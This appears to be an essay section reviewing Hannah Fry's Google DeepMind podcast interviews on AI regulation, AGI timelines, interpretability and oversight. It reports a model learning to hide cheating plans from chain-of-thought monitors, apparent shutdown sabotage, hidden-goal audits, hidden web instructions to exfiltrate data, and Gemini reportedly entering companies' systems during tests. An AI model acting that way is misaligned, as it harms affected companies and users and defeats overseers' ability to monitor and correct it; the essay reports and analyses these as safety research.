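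Google later used the conversation in a newsletter for business customers. Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025) opens with a list of Google's new agent products and omits value alignment, which Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of AI Assistants with Iason Gabriel* lists first among the episode's topics. In Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, another interviewer talked to Gabriel together with Shannon Vallor, an Edinburgh professor who co-wrote the paper. Vallor would have been an obvious second guest for Fry too.

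### Lundblad on when to regulate

Nicklas Lundblad, the company's director of public policy, argued in December for regulation that adapts as evidence comes in and focuses on reducing harm. *The Balancing Act*, a blog post by a listener named Thapliyal, lists 22 of Fry's questions and summarises Lundblad's answers.

Lundblad thought governments should mostly regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A hospital and a bank might use the same model, but it could harm patients and borrowers in different ways. He saw different countries' approaches as experiments. The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for riskier uses, the United States was leaving more to each industry's regulators, and China was concentrating on control of information. He feared that immediate restrictions on the most advanced models would stifle innovation, so he wanted to build up testing first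 and add rules gradually. He thought companies could partly regulate themselves if outsiders audited them and governments oversaw them.

He also suggested judging regulation partly by how quickly the technology spreads through the economy and brings benefits. It's a risky measure, because harmful products can spread quickly too.

Fry presented many of the arguments for stricter rules. She pointed out that governments regulate plutonium and the gene-editing tool CRISPR very strictly, and asked whether focusing on harms required knowing them in advance. If the uncertainty was unavoidable, she asked, "what about just not doing it?" She also asked whether people could trust profit-seeking companies, and whether a few of them would end up controlling AI.

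The comparison with plutonium was her strongest point. Governments control the material itself because it's too late to regulate its use once someone has built a bomb. Hassabis had made a similar argument in August about openly released models, which a company can't take back once people have downloaded them. A law that covers only uses would be weakest for the systems that worried him. As Thapliyal summarises the discussion, many regulatory decisions deal with potential harm without a blanket ban, which is true but doesn't settle whether very capable AI is an exception.

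Lundblad himself brought up the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that all use of technology is an exercise of power. Jonas also argued that when humanity's future is at stake, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for evidence.

None of the 22 questions mentions a specific proposal for a stricter law on the most advanced models, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed about two months earlier. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. A supporter of the bill could have told Fry what Lundblad's gradual approach would miss.

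### Where Fry pressed and where she moved on

Fry usually started these interviews with products that people were already using or would soon be able to buy. Her conversation with Hassabis turned to hype after about nine minutes, the staged release of models after 24 and open release after 28. Just before the 32nd minute, he admitted that nobody knows how to contain an AGI. This was probably the most alarming thing he said, and they discussed it for little more than a minute before moving on to regulation.

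She was also gentle with Gabriel about AI companions. He said there was evidence that they could improve people's mental health and their dealings with others. Fry asked "In what way?", and he mentioned improved wellbeing and the chance to rehearse conversations. In Google Workspace's shortened transcript, she then moves on to the market for assistants. Part of his evidence was what users reported. A year earlier, a British court had sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, the man with the crossbow in Fry's later BBC film, whose chatbot companion had encouraged him.

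Fry's closing reflections left little time to return to these topics. The conclusion of Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* starts at 49:58 in an episode of about 50 minutes, and her closing remarks after the Gabriel interview lasted little more than a minute. These timings come from the episode notes, which don't include her words.

Fry pressed Lundblad hardest. She reminded him that his boss, Hassabis, had told her he wanted to regulate the most advanced models in a couple of years, and asked, "Why not now?" Lundblad argued that governments needed good tests first. His argument has some merit, since a regulator without tests would be guessing, but a law could have required developers to help build the tests in the meantime.

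She also asked whether Google DeepMind considered any applications off limits and how it chose its projects. The company relied on Google's published AI principles for these decisions. On 4 February 2025, two months after the episode, Google removed from those principles its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

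## 2025 and 2026: AGI expected within years, and how to understand and oversee it

Most of Fry's episodes in 2025 and 2026 were about science and products. Those from 2025 covered healthcare, robots, drug design, ecology, creative tools, the Genie 3 world model, driverless cars and AlphaFold, and those from 2026 covered AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, weather forecasting, the human genome and the brain. The remaining episodes dealt more with what happens as AI becomes general and whether people will be able to understand and control it.

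In April 2025, David Silver argued for an "era of experience", in which systems learn mainly by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, and depend less on human writing. According to MyPodcastData, he saw this as a way to reach artificial superintelligence, a general AI far more capable than any human. Two weeks later, Murray Shanahan discussed consciousness in animals and machines, and people's habit of treating AI as human.

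### Legg's levels and his test for AGI

Fry opened Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) by saying "AGI is coming", though she added that everyone seemed to be saying this. The transcripts of this interview and the next are machine-generated, so a few quoted words may differ from the recordings.

Legg described three levels of AI. He set the bar for minimal AGI at what people can typically do, because a higher bar would exclude many people we all consider generally intelligent. Full AGI could do everything human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence would go far beyond that, but Legg admitted that every definition of it he had tried had a significant problem.

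Fry asked Legg about rival definitions of AGI, such as the ability to pass a 2,500-question exam, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen or turn $100,000 into $1 million. Legg thought the money test was too narrow, because a trading program might pass it without being able to do anything else. *Levels of AGI*, a paper he co-wrote that is recommended in the episode notes, makes the same distinction by grading performance and generality separately. It classes AlphaFold as superhuman at one narrow task.

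His own test has two stages:

1. The AI attempts a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how people typically perform. If it falls short on any of them, it isn't a minimal AGI.
2. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for something that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may look inside the system. If it finds nothing, Legg would call the system an AGI for most practical purposes.

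The second stage is a good idea, because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed set of tasks. The first stage may be stricter than Legg intends. If "typical" means at least the median human score, and a person's skills are unrelated, the chance of reaching the median on all ten of ten tasks is about 1 in 1,000. Real skills are related, so more people would pass, but hardly anyone would pass thousands of tasks. Unless Legg set the pass marks well below the median, his minimal AGI would have fewer weak spots than almost any human.

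In December 2025 he thought AI's abilities were still uneven. It could speak about 150 languages, but it was bad at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job. It also had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. He expected researchers to fix these problems with better data and new designs, such as a memory whose contents the developers gradually train back into the model.

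Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. Fry said he had been "incredibly consistent" for over a decade, and he pointed to his blog from 2009. In 2022, however, he had said about 2030.

He was sure that AI would go beyond human intelligence, and compared the brain with a data centre:

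| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 million watts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about a million |
| Signal frequency | about 100 per second | 10 billion per second | 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

These figures make it hard to believe that the brain is the most intelligent thing physics allows. But we can't infer from them how soon anyone will learn to use the extra capacity, or how much of it current designs waste.

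### Can an AI reason its way to good behaviour?

Legg's main idea for safety is "system two safety", named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking (system one) and slow, deliberate thinking (system two). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Legg wants an AI facing an ethical problem to set out the situation, the possible actions and their likely consequences, and then judge the actions by the ethical norms people have given it. A simple rule against lying fails if a lie would save someone from a murderer, but an AI that thinks the case through can see why. He thinks such a system could in principle become more ethical than people because it would apply its principles more consistently.

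Fry doubted that a machine that hadn't lived as a human could ground its ethics in human experience. Legg replied that its training data came largely from people, and that agents and robots would learn more from contact with the world. He added that there is no single human ethics. Fry then said that saving as many lives as possible is a reasonable rule for a driverless car, but that a doctor can't kill one healthy patient to save five others. She asked how he would make sure that the AI reasoned in the right direction.

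He said nobody could guarantee it, just as no honest surgeon promises that an operation is 100% safe. Developers would have to test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and withdraw them if they failed too often. A bad result in Google DeepMind's existing tests for hacking or bioweapons could also stop a release. This approach is sensible, but a faulty model could harm far more people than a surgeon's mistake, because millions may be using it.

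The bigger difficulty is that a system can know what is right without doing it. Legg's definition of intelligence allows for bad goals, so a more capable system might get better at explaining ethics, and at giving the explanation its developers want to read, without behaving more ethically. Legg was aware of part of this problem. He said people must check that the written reasoning is "an accurate reflection" of what the system is trying to do, and that they need ways to look inside it. His proposal therefore depends on interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

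He said the work was urgent because global competition might make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence, so someone had to work out how to make it "super ethical". Fry didn't ask whether Google DeepMind could do anything about that competition. She then asked what would happen to people who no longer had anything to offer the economy.

### Work and income after AGI

Legg thought exchanging physical and mental work for a share of what the economy produces "may not work the same anymore". He expected far more goods and services, so the problem would be how to distribute them. He had no answer, and said far too few people were working on it.

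Legg expected uneven change more than sudden upheaval over the next few years. A software team that once needed 100 engineers might need 20 with good AI tools. Fry asked about the other 80, and about graduates who were already having trouble finding their first jobs. Legg's rule of thumb was that AI will be able to do part of any job a person can do entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop, including a lot of highly paid work in law, finance and programming. Plumbers are safer for a while because a robot would have to be good enough and cheap enough to replace them, and so are influencers because their followers want a particular human being.

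This is useful advice for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't help the 80 engineers much. If their old employer makes more money with fewer people, the country may be richer while they are poorer, and they would get some of the gain only through taxes, benefits or owning shares.

Legg had told the heads of leading British universities that every department should study what AGI means for its subject. Fry compared the situation with March 2020, when experts were warning about the pandemic and people were still going to the pub. Legg agreed that it felt a bit like that, but he thought much of the public was ahead of the experts. He said experts like to believe that their own subject is too deep for AI, and often judge AI by a model they tried a year ago.

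In her closing remarks Fry said that "humans are not very good at exponentials" and that we are "right on the bend of the curve". As a mathematician she knows that an exponential curve has no particular bend. It grows by the same factor in every equal period, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on the graph's scale. She is still right in practice that if a quantity keeps doubling, people who wait until the change is obvious have little time left. She added that Legg had "a habit of being right in the past", but the date of this forecast hasn't come, so it can't be judged yet.

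### Hassabis on uneven abilities and the race

Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025) came out five days later. In it, Hassabis said his company's timelines for AGI were five to ten years. He and Legg may have been forecasting different things, which would explain why Hassabis sounds more cautious. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full AGI three to six years later, full AGI comes between 2031 and 2034, within Hassabis's range.

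Hassabis wanted an AGI to be consistent. He called the systems of the time "jagged intelligences" because they could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make mistakes in school-level problems. He also thought they often gave an answer when they should have said that they didn't know. Fry asked whether Gemini could give a confidence score, as AlphaFold does, suggesting that it must already have a probability for each next word. Hassabis said it does, but that these probabilities don't measure its confidence in a whole statement. A model might split the probability between two phrasings of a well-learned fact, for example, or give a high probability to every word of a false claim.

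In August 2026 Fry devoted an episode to this problem. Her guest was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, who has spent 30 years on the mathematics of uncertainty. His work includes Bayesian methods, in which a system gives each possible explanation a probability and revises it as evidence comes in.

Hassabis thought AGI would also need world models, which learn how objects move and what causes what. He argued that text leaves out much of this, because smells or the angles of a robot's joints are hard to put into words. His team had connected Genie, which generates an interactive world, to SIMA, an agent that tries to carry out tasks in it. Together they could produce a nearly endless supply of training exercises. But Genie's physics was only approximately right, so researchers were testing such models on simple cases like balls rolling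 down tracks. A robot that learned from wrong physics might drop things or hurt someone.

Fry reminded him that he had once said he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cure cancer first, and she asked whether something had been lost. "I think we lost and gained something," he said. He had originally planned to move towards AGI slowly, studying each step and using specialised systems like AlphaFold to help people in the meantime. He said chatbots had brought in more money and let the public try AI, but had also created a "pretty crazy race condition" that made careful science harder. He thought his company was getting the balance right, though he is not a neutral judge of that and also told Fry that he lives for competition.

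Hassabis expected AI's effect to be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution's and to happen ten times faster, over about a decade instead of a century. The comparison can't be precise, but it explains why he was worried about institutions. Unions and other protections took generations to develop in the nineteenth century. He thought a basic income might be part of the answer this time, and he liked the idea of letting people vote on how to spend public money, with more influence for those whose past choices had turned out well. Such a voting system would need an agreed measure of a good result, and whoever chose the measure would have a lot of power.

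### General intelligence made of many agents

Hassabis hoped to combine Gemini, Genie and the other projects into "one big model" that might be an early candidate for AGI. The episode of 23 June 2026, "When millions of AI agents meet", explored a different possibility. Its notes in Moon FM name no guest but recommend three papers whose first author is Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind.

One of these, *Distributional AGI Safety*, argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI. Suppose a company wants to test a new drug. One agent plans the trial and pays a second to search the literature, a third to do the statistics and a fourth to write the application. Each is good at only one part, but together they can do the whole job. If researchers gave Legg's test to each agent separately, all four would fail, and nobody would notice that the group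 might pass.

Aligning each agent wouldn't be enough either, since well-behaved agents can together produce a bad result, as traders do in a market crash. Tomašev and his colleagues therefore propose controlled markets for agents, with limited access to the outside world, lasting identities and reputations, records people can audit, and ways to halt trading when something goes wrong. But a developer can leave the controlled market if an open one is faster or cheaper, so the proposal probably needs the backing of law, or of the few companies whose models most agents use.

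The episode also covered "cognitive monoculture", in which agents running on the same model can make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check a piece of work and each misses a fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they make the same mistakes, all three miss it 10% of the time. The episode also discussed traps for agents, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send away the user's data. Fry had discussed agent security in October 2025 with Four Flynn, who leads security at Google DeepMind, in a two-part interview about cyberattacks and the people behind them.

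### What interpretability can and can't show

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, was the guest on 10 July 2026. A language model runs on billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by engineers, and researchers in this field try to find out what those numbers do. The episode notes call this research "absolutely essential" for safe AI but also mention its "inherent limits".

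In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with its own podcast, Nanda had said the hope of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", according to extracts in the forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He didn't expect interpretability to provide the robust guarantees some people want.

The sparse autoencoder, a tool he and Fry discussed, shows why. At each step a model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few items from a much larger dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each item stands for, which might be French text or flattery. But the combination never matches the original list exactly, and the part it leaves out might contain something dangerous. In 2025 Nanda's team reported that a much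 simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests from users, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Reading the model's written reasoning is often easier. Nanda's team did this to investigate reports that models would sabotage a shutdown command to finish a task. They found that Gemini was confused about which instruction mattered more, although its behavior had looked like self-preservation. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it complied. Legg wanted people to be able to see this difference between intention and accident.

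Nanda called such monitoring "very fragile" in Wiblin's interview for 80,000 Hours. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing down the plan. Developers who train a model to write more acceptable thoughts may therefore lose their best warning of bad behaviour.

Fry and Nanda also spent nearly 14 minutes on auditing models for safety. Researchers can test an audit by giving a model a hidden goal and asking others to find it. In an experiment at Anthropic, three of four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The result is encouraging, though the teams knew there was something to find. Interpretability can already identify some unsafe models and correctly clear some safe ones, but an audit that finds no problem doesn't prove that a model is safe.

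The episode of 1 October is about watermarking, a more limited kind of oversight. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in AI-generated text, pictures or video that software can later detect, and a newer version marks proteins designed with AI. Watermarking helps people trace what a model made if the model's developer chose to add the mark.

### Recursive self-improvement and the Gemini tests

Fry interviewed Koray Kavukcuoglu for the episode of 19 November 2026. He had by then taken over the company, as the title of The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* indicates. According to the episode notes, they discussed why building AGI requires real products and how Gemini's design keeps changing. They also discussed "the topic on everyone's mind", recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The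 notes don't include what Fry asked about its dangers or how he replied.

Ten days later the Financial Times published an interview in which he said it was a major reason for Gemini's recent progress. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) summarises him as saying that AI now helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, produce training data and find bugs. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, the last one the day before Fry's episode. These were versions of one generation, so their number is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

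A simple calculation shows why people worry about the process. If one generation of AI takes ten months to build and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the total can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 months, however many generations follow. Chip shortages and slow experiments would end this speed-up well before then. But even a few generations would leave people less time to test each model, and a model with a hidden fault could pass it on through the code or training data it writes for the next one. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that humans would keep oversight. That oversight would mean much more if people checked the work at each stage than if they only approved the finished model.

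Kavukcuoglu was also the obvious person to ask about Gemini entering real companies' systems during tests, which Google confirmed in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that it had hacked three companies. The incident isn't in the notes for Fry's four episodes in October and November, though she or a guest may have brought it up in conversation. If she didn't raise it with Kavukcuoglu, she missed the podcast's best opportunity so far to ask about an actual loss of control.

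Fry had asked Hassabis in December 2025 whether it would take an incident to make everyone take notice. He hoped not, but thought a medium-sized one might serve as a warning and lead to international standards. He was worried about what agents might do in two or three years, and the Gemini incident came to light about nine months later. He had also argued that careful developers would win more business, because companies that use agents would insist on proper limits. That argument does not cover a company whose systems a model enters during someone else's test, because that company did not choose the model's developer.
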